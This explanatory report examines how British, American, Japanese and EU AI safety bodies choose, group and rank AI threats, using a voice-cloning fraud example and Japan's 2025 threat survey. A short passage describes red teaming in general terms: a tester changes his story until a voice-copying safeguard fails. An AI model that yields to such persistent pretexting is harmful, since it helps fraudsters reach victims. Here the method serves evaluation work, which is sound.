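# How governments and AI safety institutes identify and rank AI threats to society

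## How does a government decide which AI threats to study?

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023. The United States and Japan followed within months, and the European Union gave similar work to an office within the European Commission, its executive. None of these bodies can test every AI system for every harm, so each must decide which threats to study first. A *threat* here is a way an AI system, or someone using it, could harm people or institutions.

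Governments have a very large number of possible AI threats to choose from. A review of 74 lists of AI risks found 1,725 entries in total, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) later drew on it for the questions in their survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Many of the entries overlap, but the list is still long for an institute such as Japan's, which has about thirty staff.

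### The institutes and their powers

The UK government gave two reasons for doing the testing itself in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of what is now the AI Security Institute. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release.

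The institute has no legal right to access companies' models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think this arrangement is already under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. The lack of a legal right affects the choice of threats as well as enforcement, because the institute's staff can write about a danger but cannot measure it if it appears only in a model they cannot obtain.

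The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which opened as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and also works through voluntary agreements. Its instructions are to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to assess foreign systems for hidden backdoors. According to NIST (2026), developers often provide models with reduced safeguards or none under these agreements, which lets evaluators see what a model can do even when the public version might refuse.

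Japan's AI Safety Institute dates from February 2024 and has kept its original name. Its secretariat is part of a public IT agency, and twelve ministries and agencies and five technical bodies support it. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists three roles for it: helping the government with research, evaluation methods and standards, acting as a hub for industry and universities, and working with its foreign counterparts. None of these roles gives it power over companies. The same report says the British institute has about 200 staff and the American one about 60, and notes a December 2025 cabinet decision to double the Japanese institute's staff.

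Unlike the other three, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information from the makers of the most advanced models, request access to a model for testing, require them to reduce a risk, fine them, and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) in the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor. The Commission prefers to start with technical talks and hold these powers in reserve. The Japanese report puts the office's staff at about 60, while Agence Europe, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes a commissioner's figure of more than 140, of whom just over 40 work in the AI safety unit.

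An institute's remit partly determines which threats it studies, before any ranking begins. Japan's definition of AI safety covers physical, psychological and economic risks to society, along with fairness, privacy and transparency. The American instructions start from national security. A chatbot that worsens a lonely teenager's depression is clearly within Japan's remit but has no obvious place in the American one.

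### The vocabulary, on one example

An example makes the field's terms easier to remember. Suppose a man calls a retired woman using an AI copy of her grandson's voice, made from a short video. He says that he has crashed a car, that he needs $4,000 today, and that she must not tell his mother.

One threat is fraud with copied voices. A *threat category* groups similar threats, and this one would go under criminal misuse, perhaps with forged invoices and blackmail with fake photographs. A *threat scenario* describes concretely who causes a harm, by what steps, and to whom. For example, a criminal copies someone's voice from a video and uses it in a telephone call to trick a victim into making a bank transfer.

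A *threat model* sets out the actors, abilities and steps that the scenario requires: a recording of the grandson, software that will copy his voice, the grandmother's number, some knowledge of the family, and an account to receive the money. A good one also includes obstacles, such as a bank that delays unusual transfers. Computer security specialists used threat models well before AI institutes did. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes one variety as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack side and the defence side. Analysts can use a threat model to find the step that the fraud needs to succeed, because that step is worth testing or blocking.

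*Likelihood* is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a harm with a 1% chance of happening in any one year has a nearly 10% chance of happening over ten years. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be on a stated scale, and the rating can depend on whether it covers one incident or a year's total. Saeri and colleagues used five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Their "substantial" level covers 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" starts above a million deaths or $100 billion. One theft of $4,000 falls far below "substantial", but if the same trick works 12,500 times in a year, the total loss of $50 million falls within that level.

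An *evaluation* is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or refuses to do. Testers might send the voice program 200 requests to copy private people's voices, then count how many it carries out and how many of the copies fool a relative. In *red teaming*, people or programs act as adversaries. A tester plays the fraudster, tells the program that the voice is his own, and keeps changing his story until the safeguard fails or he runs out of ideas.

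Another common term is *uplift*, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already have. Sources differ on what to compare against. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains uplift as help beyond what the user already knows. The British institute counts only help beyond what the user could find on the internet or the dark web, which is a much harder standard to meet. If an AI system gives a fraudster instructions they could have found with a search engine, that is a good deal of uplift under the first definition and hardly any under the second. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

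### From a list of worries to a test

Staff usually collect candidate threats, group them, rank them, write scenarios for those near the top, build tests, and then revise the list. The British institute publishes enough about its methods to show most of these steps in practice.

It collects views from governments, wider society and the national security services on how severe and how common emerging risks are. It then groups these risks. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six groups: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research skills that can serve good or bad ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems that act without meaningful human oversight, societal resilience, and human influence (including manipulation and deception). The Japan AI Safety Institute's survey of threats to society, published in October 2025, went beyond the direct effects on users that its earlier evaluation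 guide had covered.

When ranking risks, the institute favours those that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, those made particularly worse by the most advanced AI, and problems that a government-backed research body is best placed to solve. It gives no weights for these criteria and no scores for the risks, so readers can see why cyberattacks made the list but not whether they rank above manipulation, or by how much. The institute says it cannot publish all of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive.

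The later stages are easier to follow. For cyber misuse, staff and government security experts identify scenarios that could cause significant harm. They work out which abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible, and how skilled the human attacker would have to be. Then they build tests for those abilities. The agenda reports more than 80 automated tests, with tasks that get harder, up to about a professional's level. Automated tests are quick, but the institute found that they often underestimate what a model can do, so specialists in cybersecurity and AI also question models by hand, much as a sophisticated attacker would.

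The institute warns that its list may change, and it has been exploring AI-generated child sexual abuse material as a possible addition. Test results can also send staff back to an earlier stage. For example, if every model refuses to copy a stranger's voice, even under pressure, voice fraud should move down the list, at least until someone releases a program that will do it.

Institutes do not always go through the stages in order, or in public. DualChem is a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. Scale first asked officials which area of national security to start on, and they chose chemistry, Scale's head of policy told FedScoop. The company then assembled 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes and put them to roughly 30 models. The models often identified a question as dual-use but in most cases answered it anyway. These results are useful to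 a government, but they do not show whether chemistry should have come first.

### Why rank, and by what

Two standard texts on risk management supply the usual justification for ranking. Saeri and colleagues cite both. They take from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, the principle that organisations must triage, because resources are finite and some risks are worse than others. They take from ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk of any kind, a rule for doing it: weigh each impact by its likelihood, then spend effort in proportion to the result. The quantity that the rule produces is the expected harm:

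expected harm = likelihood × severity

Two invented threats show the difference the rule makes. Threat A is the voice fraud, which costs households $50 million every year. Threat B is an attack with AI-written malware that shuts down a country's payment system. It has a 1% chance of happening in any given year and would cost $10 billion.

| | Yearly likelihood | Cost if it happens | Expected harm per year |
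|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 100% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Threat B | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |

An institute that ranks by likelihood puts A first and B far below it. One that ranks by expected harm puts B first and, if it follows the proportional rule, gives B twice as much effort as A. Expected harm leaves out a good deal, but it is surely the better starting point, since ranking by likelihood would leave every rare disaster unstudied until it had happened.

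The number for A comes from police and bank records, but the number for B is somebody's judgment, and the ranking depends on it. The two threats tie when B's yearly likelihood is 0.5%. If one competent expert says 0.1% and another says 3%, B's expected harm is anywhere from $10 million to $300 million, and no record of past attacks will show who is right. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". CAISSI's emphasis on demonstrable risks looks like one response to this difficulty, though it could miss the worst threats if they are the hardest to demonstrate in advance.

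An average also doesn't show how a loss is spread over time. If B happened, it would do as much financial damage at once as A does in two hundred years. A country can absorb $50 million a year more or less indefinitely, but a week without payments might put some firms out of business for good. On the other hand, B has about a 90% chance of not happening in any ten-year period, so an institute that devotes itself to B will probably have no disaster to point to when the treasury asks what its funding achieved.

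The expected-harm figure counts a $4,000 loss the same for a bank, which would not notice it, as for a pensioner, who might lose most of their savings. Saeri and colleagues therefore asked about exposure separately from severity. Their experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. People who can prevent a harm have less reason to do so when it falls on others, and the expected-harm figure does not reflect that.

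Finally, a large threat may be one that nobody can do much about. Suppose a year of research would help banks and software firms cut voice fraud by half, saving $25 million a year, while the same effort spent on the payments attack would lower its yearly chance only from 1% to 0.9%, saving an expected $10 million. The research should go to voice fraud, although its expected harm is half that of the payments attack. A small institute should choose threats by how much harm its own work would remove, which the proportional rule doesn't measure. The British criterion about solutions that suit a government research body is a rough attempt to account for this. That criterion may also count against studying voice fraud, if the police and the banks would have done the work anyway.

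Even a ranking that took account of all this would only put the threats in order. The government would still have to decide how much voice fraud the country should tolerate, and how unlikely a payments collapse must be before a model may go on sale. The Commons committee put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and it wants the government to make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

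## How did Japan's AI Safety Institute survey threats to society?

For its 2025 survey of threats to society, Japan's AI Safety Institute hired NRI SecureTechnologies, a cybersecurity company, to collect news stories and studies, pick out the most important ones, and ask ten organisations what they were seeing in practice. The institute did not try to calculate expected harm. The results are in its *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025). The Japanese original, *AIセーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書* (2025), also has about forty pages of interview minutes, which are worth reading because they sometimes differ from the summaries in the main text.

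### Effects beyond the user

The institute had published guides to evaluating and red teaming AI systems in September 2024 and revised both in March 2025. The guides focus on direct effects, and the grandmother in the voice fraud example falls outside that focus because the fraudster uses the AI system and she only answers the phone.

The 2025 survey covers effects on individuals, institutions and whole industries. The researchers call these effects "socio-technical", meaning they come from the interaction between an AI system and the people, organisations and rules around it. Copied voices, for instance, do more damage where banks accept instructions by telephone.

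The report's practical purpose is clearest in the Japan AI Safety Institute's announcement of it, *「AIセーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書」の公開* (2025). The institute needed to understand developments in society before it could plan its future work, including further revisions of the two guides. The announcement's English text calls the subject "specific threat scenarios", but the Japanese wording is closer to "threat situations". "Situations" fits better because most of the results are broad threat categories with real incidents as examples.

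### From 56 documents to 12 topics

The researchers took search terms such as "disinformation" and "work environment" from academic papers on the social effects of AI, then searched public sources in Japan and abroad. They write that they collected about 50 documents, and that about 70% were news reports because they wanted cases that were already having a large effect on society. But the appendix lists 56 documents, of which 44 (79%) are news items, seven are academic papers and five are reports. All but two of the news items are in Japanese, and foreign events, such as a fraud in Hong Kong, appear mostly when a Japanese-language outlet had covered them.

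The researchers chose 20 documents from this collection that they judged high on three criteria: how much the matter affects society, how likely it is to occur, and how specific it is to AI. They then read more widely about these 20, restated each as a type of harm instead of a single incident, and merged the ones that overlapped, which left 12 topics. For example, they used two cases from the collection to illustrate one topic, the use of AI in cyberattacks. In the Hong Kong case, a finance worker paid out about $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. In the other, a 25-year-old man was arrested in Japan for allegedly using AI to create ransomware.

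The researchers published no scores or weights, and they don't define the criteria, name the people who applied them or identify the 20 documents. The British institute also gives criteria without scores, but the Japanese institute lists its full collection, so readers can see some of what was left out. The appendix includes news stories about an automated service for making false emergency calls and about a court that ordered Air Canada to pay damages for its chatbot's wrong answer. Neither story appears in the findings, and readers can't tell which criterion each one failed. A second team could follow the same steps with the same 56 documents and produce a different but defensible list.

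Likelihood is especially hard to apply as a criterion here because most of the news items describe something that has already happened. It would be more useful to estimate how often it will happen again, but the researchers set no time period for that. "Influence" is also vague, because it could mean the harm to one victim or the number of victims.

For the interviews, the researchers picked five of the 12 topics. They used the same three criteria and also required that either some organisation was feeling the effects directly or the effects were prominent in Japan. They then chose two organisations for each topic.

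| Heading | Topic | Related safety elements | Organisations interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and law | Overreliance on generative AI | Human-centric, safety, transparency | Education company's think tank; university |
| | Bias in outputs | Human-centric, fairness, transparency | None |
| | Use in cyberattacks | Safety, security | Two security vendors |
| | Obscene material | Human-centric, safety, privacy, transparency | Child-protection group; online patrol group |
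| Economic activity | Rights in generated content | Privacy, transparency | None |
| | Employment | Human-centric | Financial company; IT company |
| | Flood of generated content | Transparency | None |
| | Economic inequality | Human-centric, fairness | None |
| | Leaks of confidential information | Privacy, security | None |
| Information space | False information | Human-centric, safety, transparency | Fact-checking non-profit; news organisation |
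| | Diversity | Human-centric, fairness | None |
| Environment | Environmental effects | Human-centric | None |

For the seven topics without interviews, the researchers relied only on published sources, which vary considerably in kind and quality. They illustrate leaks with the case of Samsung employees who pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. For inequality, they cite a projection that Japan's deficit in digital trade will grow from about 6 trillion yen in 2024 to 28 trillion by 2035. For the flood of generated content, they cite a study in which about a third of participants in online surveys had used AI tools to write their answers. Much of the section on bias concerns GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, language models that their makers had replaced several times by 2025, so it is evidence that the problem has existed but doesn't establish how bad it is in current systems.

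The researchers also looked for benefits under several topics. They report a survey in which 85% of employees with disabilities or neurodivergent conditions said that generative AI made their workplace more inclusive. Surveys of threats don't usually cover benefits, but including them helps a government consider what it would lose by restricting a technology.

### The borrowed headings and the matrix

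The researchers took the four headings from a table of AI risks in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版） 別添（付属資料）* (2025), the appendix to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The table uses them as subdivisions of "social risks". The researchers acknowledge that social risks in the guidelines and socio-technical effects in the survey are not necessarily the same concept, but consider them close enough because both concern AI's effects on society.

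The guidelines had a different purpose. According to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2025), an overview by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its economy ministry (METI), the main guidelines set out what businesses should do and why, and the appendix helps them work out how to do it. The scheme therefore suits a company checking whether it has forgotten anything better than it suits a threat survey. For instance, it puts cyberattacks under "ethics and law", where few people would look for them.

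Borrowing the headings still had advantages, because Japanese companies and ministries already knew them and the researchers could use the guidelines' definitions of AI developers, providers and users when they listed who might be affected by each topic or responsible for it. The headings probably had little effect on which threats made the list, because the researchers describe them as a way of organising findings they already had. They sorted the news items under the same headings, with 18 under ethics and law, 15 under the information space, nine under economic activity and only two under the environment.

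A matrix then uses dots to show which of the 12 topics relate to each of six "key elements of AI safety" from the institute's evaluation guide: human-centric, safety, fairness, privacy protection, ensuring security and transparency. The third column of the table above lists these links in words. Of the 26 dots, eight are under human-centric and six under transparency, but only four are under safety and two under security.

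The matrix is the closest link between the survey and the institute's testing work. Someone revising the evaluation guide could check the privacy column and find three social problems to consider: obscene material, rights in generated content, and leaks. But a dot doesn't show why a problem belongs in a column or how strongly it relates to it. Employment and the environment each have a single dot, in the human-centric column, although testing whether AI replaces clerks is completely different from measuring electricity use.

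### One topic from the news to the interviews

The interviews added more on sexual images than on any other topic. As with every topic, the researchers began with published sources. A Japanese newspaper had reported that police received more than 100 requests for advice in 2024 about AI-generated sexual images of minors. A University of Oxford study had found more than 35,000 publicly available models for making deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), which had been downloaded more than 15 million times in total. Many of these models turn ordinary photographs of women into sexual images without the women's consent.

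South Korea made it a crime in September 2024 to possess or view sexual deepfakes, and Britain announced a ban in 2025 on AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Japan had no comparable national law when the survey appeared. Tottori Prefecture had amended a local ordinance in 2024, but the amendment covered only images of real children, and a Meiji University professor had warned that images of invented children might go unpunished.

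The child-protection group explained why this was so hard to police. Japan's child pornography law applies only to images of real children, so it clearly doesn't cover a child invented by software. But AI can also put a real child's face on an invented body, or an invented face on a real child's body. The group said the courts had not settled whether a real face was enough, and that police and prosecutors, who rely on precedent, tended to hesitate over such cases. The police told some people who asked for help that it would be difficult. A separate ban on distributing obscene material could apply, but its penalties are fairly light, and the group believed that simply making such an image on a website was not illegal.

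The group wanted the law to cover images that closely resemble real children. It also asked for a specialist police unit and for more companies to join Take It Down, a service people can use to have sexual images of themselves removed from participating platforms. When asked for figures, the group said nobody in Japan had any, because it is hard to tell whether an image came from AI. The English translation omits this answer and mistakenly prints the reasons for choosing the interviewees instead.

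Between March and June 2025, the online patrol group searched closed communities and anonymous message boards and found more than 250 cases of sexual images made from pictures of real minors. Twenty of these cases had victims at primary school. The group searched where it expected to find a lot of this material, so the count shows that the problem is real but does not measure how common it is across the internet. The group did not count images of invented children because its work is to report cases with a real victim.

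The main text says the group could identify real children with 95 to 99% accuracy, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's minutes attribute those percentages to a separate check by a research body. Members of the group judged the images by eye, from long experience. A news organisation working with them then asked the research body to check ten of the images, and it put the probability that these showed real people at 95 to 99%. The percentages therefore describe the research body's confidence, not how often the group was right, and ten images are too few to establish an error rate for 250.

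The patrol group's description of what happens to victims doesn't depend on that figure. Whenever one of its reports led to the person responsible, that person was a classmate. If a platform removes the altered image, the original clothed photograph often stays online, where someone else can use it. Victims who want to identify an anonymous poster on a foreign platform may have to bring a civil case at their own expense. The group also found an image labelled as AI-made that it thought showed real abuse. The label may have been meant to avoid prosecution. If the group was right, the lack of a rule on images of invented children also makes it harder to protect real children.

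The researchers concluded from the two interviews that abuse images of children were the most serious part of the topic, that someone should investigate their extent in Japan, and that the country needed to debate its law. They also recommended controls to stop AI systems from producing such images. But the patrol group's impression was that the large developers were already mostly preventing this, and nearly all the services it had examined existed specifically to make sexual images. It had listed about 50 such services in November 2024. Most had since become inaccessible, but new ones had replaced them. An institute that tested only the best-known models might therefore see mostly refusals and learn little about this harm.

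### What the other interviews added

One of the two security vendors had seen no dramatic change in how sophisticated cyberattacks were, while the other said both their number and quality had risen dramatically. The first vendor said criminals were using AI mainly to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords, in larger numbers and more natural Japanese. It said malicious software that gets its next command from a language model existed but was probably still experimental. The researchers concluded that both the number and quality of attacks had increased.

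Some of the second vendor's figures differ between the minutes and the main text. In the minutes, the current volume of phishing is seven to eight times the 2023 average, and 79.6% of new email threats in August 2025 were aimed at Japan. In the main text, the increase is from fiscal year 2023 to fiscal year 2024, and about 80% is the share of new phishing emails written in Japanese. These errors don't change the general picture, but other people are likely to quote the figures. Both vendors also sell protection against such attacks, so it is worth looking for confirmation elsewhere.

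To study AI's effect on employment, the researchers interviewed a financial company and an IT company, both chosen because they were actively using generative AI. More than 80% of the financial company's staff had tried it, and the company's own questionnaire suggested an efficiency gain of about 30%. The company declined to answer a question about moving staff to other jobs. The IT company said its employees had little fear of being replaced, but explained that it was growing and created new kinds of work every year, and that firms in other circumstances might feel differently. The researchers concluded that AI was, for the moment, mostly complementing human work, but two employers enthusiastic about AI were likely to give that impression. The researchers did not interview a union, a displaced worker or a company that was cutting jobs, although they mention in their literature review that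 DBS, a Singaporean bank, expected to cut 4,000 jobs.

The fact-checking non-profit had the impression that AI-made false information had been increasing since late 2024. It also said that cruder fakes were still more common and that Japan was behind other countries in this respect, but the main text omits both remarks. The non-profit attributed the increase in its checks, from about ten a month in 2022 to 40 in 2025, to its own greater capacity, so these figures are not evidence of a fourfold rise in falsehoods.

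The interviews on overreliance covered only its milder harms. The literature review describes the suicides of a 14-year-old boy in Florida and a Belgian man after long conversations with chatbots, but the interviewees, a university and an education company's think tank, talked about essays and homework. The university had no firm evidence that students were thinking less critically, only stories of students producing surprisingly good answers in 15 minutes. A psychiatrist or a suicide helpline could have told the researchers more about such deaths.

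### Five problems, three levels and hardly any tests

The final chapter reduces the 12 topics to five problems. The two technical problems are the quality of training data and the many kinds of harm that inappropriate outputs can cause. The two social problems are widening inequality and people's poor understanding of what AI can and cannot do. The institutional problem is how the law should treat AI-generated material, which covers both copyright and the images of partly or wholly fictitious children.

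The researchers propose responses to these problems at three levels. National and regional governments should study how differences in AI use affect inequality, bring AI into schools and keep working on the law. Companies that build or supply AI should improve their training data, adjust their guardrails (the controls that block harmful outputs) and attach a record of origin to generated content. Companies that use AI should retrain staff and manage the risks. Individuals should keep learning and check the source of any information they come across, the evidence for it and what else is known about it.

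Most of this is too vague for anyone to check later whether it was done. The advice to individuals is sensible, but it rests on a poorly sourced figure. The researchers write that people recognise only 14.5% of false information as false. They took this figure from the fact-checking non-profit, and neither names the study it came from. The advice on records of origin omits the patrol group's objection, made in the researchers' own interviews, that a screenshot removes such a record and that software for removing watermarks already exists.

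The chapter offers even less to the people who test AI systems. Guardrails and records of origin are the only measures that an evaluator could check directly, and the researchers don't say how. The chapter contains no test questions, pass marks or list of systems to examine, and it proposes no changes to the two guides that the survey was supposed to help revise. A government could reasonably survey threats first and write the tests later, but for sexual images alone the test writers would still have to decide which services to examine and how closely an invented face may resemble a real child's.

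### What this design can find

The institute's collection, made mostly of news, contains harms with dates, places and victims, and news can reveal a new kind of fraud long before anyone publishes a study of it. The collection also showed the institute the situation in Japan in particular, where foreign criminals used to struggle with the language but now have software that writes Japanese. A small staff can also do this kind of work quickly.

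But newsrooms choose stories that are new, vivid and easy to explain. A slow loss of skill among office workers is none of these, and victims of sexual images may not want publicity. Newsrooms are especially unlikely to cover threats that have not yet caused harm. The 12 topics include neither AI-assisted weapons that could cause mass casualties nor the loss of human control over an AI system. Of the three dangers the American institute gives as examples in its instructions, only cyberattacks are on the list.

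The researchers don't explain these absences, but their method makes them unsurprising. They looked for effects that AI was already having on society or was about to have, relied mainly on news, and appear to have required both a high likelihood and a large influence. A rare disaster would probably fail the likelihood requirement, however many people it might kill. The method would have left out such threats regardless of their size, so their absence is no evidence that they are small. The institute needs other sources of information about them, such as tests of dangerous capabilities or the judgment of specialists.

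A single well-informed group can show that a law has a gap by identifying one type of image that the police cannot act on. But interviews with ten organisations cannot establish how many children are affected, or whether employment is a bigger problem than phishing. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that the interview findings are the views of each organisation, that the 12 topics are not comprehensive, and that both the technology and its social setting are changing fast. It calls for continual review of the topics, but sets no date for the next survey and names no event that would prompt one.

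## How are the categories of threat chosen?

Japan's AI Safety Institute sorted its findings under headings from a government guide for businesses. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined dozens of earlier lists. The British institute picks threats that suit a government research body. The European Union asked independent experts to draft a list and revise it in response to comments from companies, governments and campaign groups. The results differ so much that a threat with its own heading in one scheme can be missing from another.

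AI-assisted fraud and concentration of power show the differences. Fraud, such as the telephone call to the grandmother, leaves bank and police records. Concentration of power means that a company, a government or a small group gains lasting control over other people because it controls the strongest AI systems. It leaves no such records, and by the time anyone can prove it has happened, it may be too late to do much about it.

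### Combining earlier lists

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier lists of AI risks into one public database. The team searched academic databases using rules set in advance, asked the authors they found to suggest other documents, and checked both the works each document cited and the works that cited it. The collection grew from 43 documents to 65 by March 2025, when it contained 1,612 risks, and had reached 74 documents and 1,725 risks by the time Saeri and colleagues used it for their expert survey.

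The team sorted the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They chose the existing classification that best suited their purpose and tried to put every risk into it. When a risk didn't fit, they changed a category, added a new one or rearranged the classification, and kept trying until it worked. They repeated this process when new documents arrived. For example, the classification at first had 23 subdomains and later gained a 24th for harms that arise when several AI systems interact.

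The finished scheme has seven domains. The shares below come from the version with 65 documents.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 19% | 76% |
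| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 75% |

While sorting, the team noticed that earlier authors had classified two different things. Some listed harms and hazards, such as misuse or poor training data, while others listed causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake. Because one cause can lead to many harms, a single set of headings could not cover both. The team therefore built a separate causal taxonomy from three questions: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release.

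In the voice fraud, a human causes the harm on purpose, after the AI system has been released. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong account number for a payment, the customer may also lose $4,000, but the AI system causes the loss and nobody intends it. An institute would test for the fraud by checking whether a program refuses to copy a stranger's voice, and for the mistaken payment by checking whether the chatbot's answers are accurate.

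Humans caused 39% of the risks in the database and AI systems 41%, with the rest unclear or due to something else. Harms were intended in 34% of the risks and unintended in 35%. For the remaining 31%, the original authors had not clearly specified whether anyone intended the harm. Slattery and colleagues did not fill such gaps, because they recorded each risk as its authors had presented it. An institute that wants to test for one of these risks has to work out the missing details itself.

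The best argument for combining lists is that individual lists are so incomplete. The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 19. A government that picked one of these lists at random would probably miss most of the subdomains.

The shares in the table depend partly on how finely each author divides a subject, and they don't measure how likely or severe the risks are. Risks from several interacting AI systems make up 3% of the database but appear in only 5% of the documents, so about three documents supplied nearly 50 entries. Competition between AI developers or states makes up only 1% of the entries, although it appears in 21% of documents and the 272 experts later put it among the five most severe risks. Comparing lists can reveal a gap in one of them, but a synthesis will still miss any threat that nobody has written about.

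### Choosing what suits the institute

The British institute's six domains are a plan of work, so they don't need to cover every threat. Three concern people who use AI to do harm: cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse. "Autonomous systems" also includes misuse that escalates out of control, and "human influence" includes influence that people don't notice. "Societal resilience" is the broadest and covers risks that emerge as advanced AI spreads and interacts with economic and social structures.

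The AI Security Institute's criteria are severe and widespread harm, threats to national security, dependence on the most advanced AI, and solutions that suit a government-backed research body. Its agenda is inconsistent about whether a risk must meet both of the first two. In one passage, the institute favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security. In another, it describes its chosen domains as those that could do both. Voice fraud could qualify under the first version because its total cost is large, but it would probably fail the second because thefts of $4,000 rarely threaten national security. The inconsistency may just be loose drafting, and the institute's inclusion of a criminal misuse domain suggests that it applies the wider version. But a future director who wanted to drop that domain could cite the narrower one.

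Fraud also fits the criterion of dependence on advanced AI poorly, because a criminal can copy a voice with a fairly modest program. It fits the criterion of suitability for government better, because the institute works on its criminal threat models with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), law enforcement and national security partners, who have information that outside researchers would struggle to get. The agenda says it is still uncertain which kinds of crime AI will increase most, which is a good reason to do the research.

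Concentration of power could be severe and widespread, and it depends on advanced AI more than almost any other threat. But a government research body may not be the right organisation to deal with it. Staff can measure whether a model deceives people, but they can't learn from a laboratory test who will own the models in ten years. The remedies probably lie with competition authorities, courts and parliaments. The institute also relies on the goodwill of the companies whose power would be in question, and it belongs to a government that might itself misuse AI to gain power. "Societal resilience" is broad enough to include concentration of power, but the institute's short descriptions of its domains don't mention it.

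An institute that chooses categories by mandate gets a short list that its staff can act on, with partners for each domain. Readers may mistake it for a list of the worst threats. A threat may be missing because it is mild, because it belongs to another agency, or because it does not suit the kind of research the institute does.

### Negotiating a list

The European list had to fit a legal definition. The EU's AI Act defines a *systemic risk* as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on a model. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental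 rights or society as a whole. Companies that make the most advanced models must assess and reduce such risks. They can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which names the risks they must always consider.

The drafting began with a public consultation in 2024. The AI Office's *Background Consultation Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024) invited model developers, the companies that build on their models, academics, rights holders, civil society groups and public authorities to answer questions. Their answers were to form the basis of the first draft. The office received 427 submissions and selected independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text.

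In November 2024 the chairs proposed six systemic risks in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024):

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models
- the automated use of models for AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

Under the draft, companies "may" identify other risks, such as major accidents or large-scale invasions of privacy. The chairs had evidently drawn up a list before settling the criteria for it, since they asked readers what should make a risk systemic. They also asked which risks to add first and how to deal with AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

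A survey on this draft received 354 responses. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the draft listed bias last and only in a narrow form, despite extensive research on bias in existing models (CDT, 2024). It also objected that the draft did not address invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content, although there was clear evidence of both.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the six risks to five. The chairs moved automated AI research into a category called "loss of human oversight", explaining that a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves. They kept discrimination but limited it to illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies. They also dropped some examples under manipulation, including loss of trust in the media and AI's tendency to make knowledge more uniform.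 They put privacy and sexual images on a list of additional risks, which companies now had to consider.

This time the chairs published their criteria. Some came from the legal definition. Others covered how fast the harm could happen, whether it could set off further harms, whether it could be reversed, and whether a few people or events could cause a great deal of it. The last three criteria were practical: the risk had to be sufficiently recognised in major international documents, model developers had to be able to assess it, and earlier work had to have shown that at least parts of it could be assessed.

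The practical criteria make sense for a code that companies must follow, because requiring them to measure something unmeasurable would achieve little. But the criteria favour threats that researchers already know how to test. Testers have sets of questions about dangerous chemistry but no comparable test for whether a model will help a ruler stay in power indefinitely. Using international recognition as a criterion also makes the lists less independent than they look. If drafters add a risk to their list because it appears on three others, the agreement among the four lists does not reflect four separate judgments.

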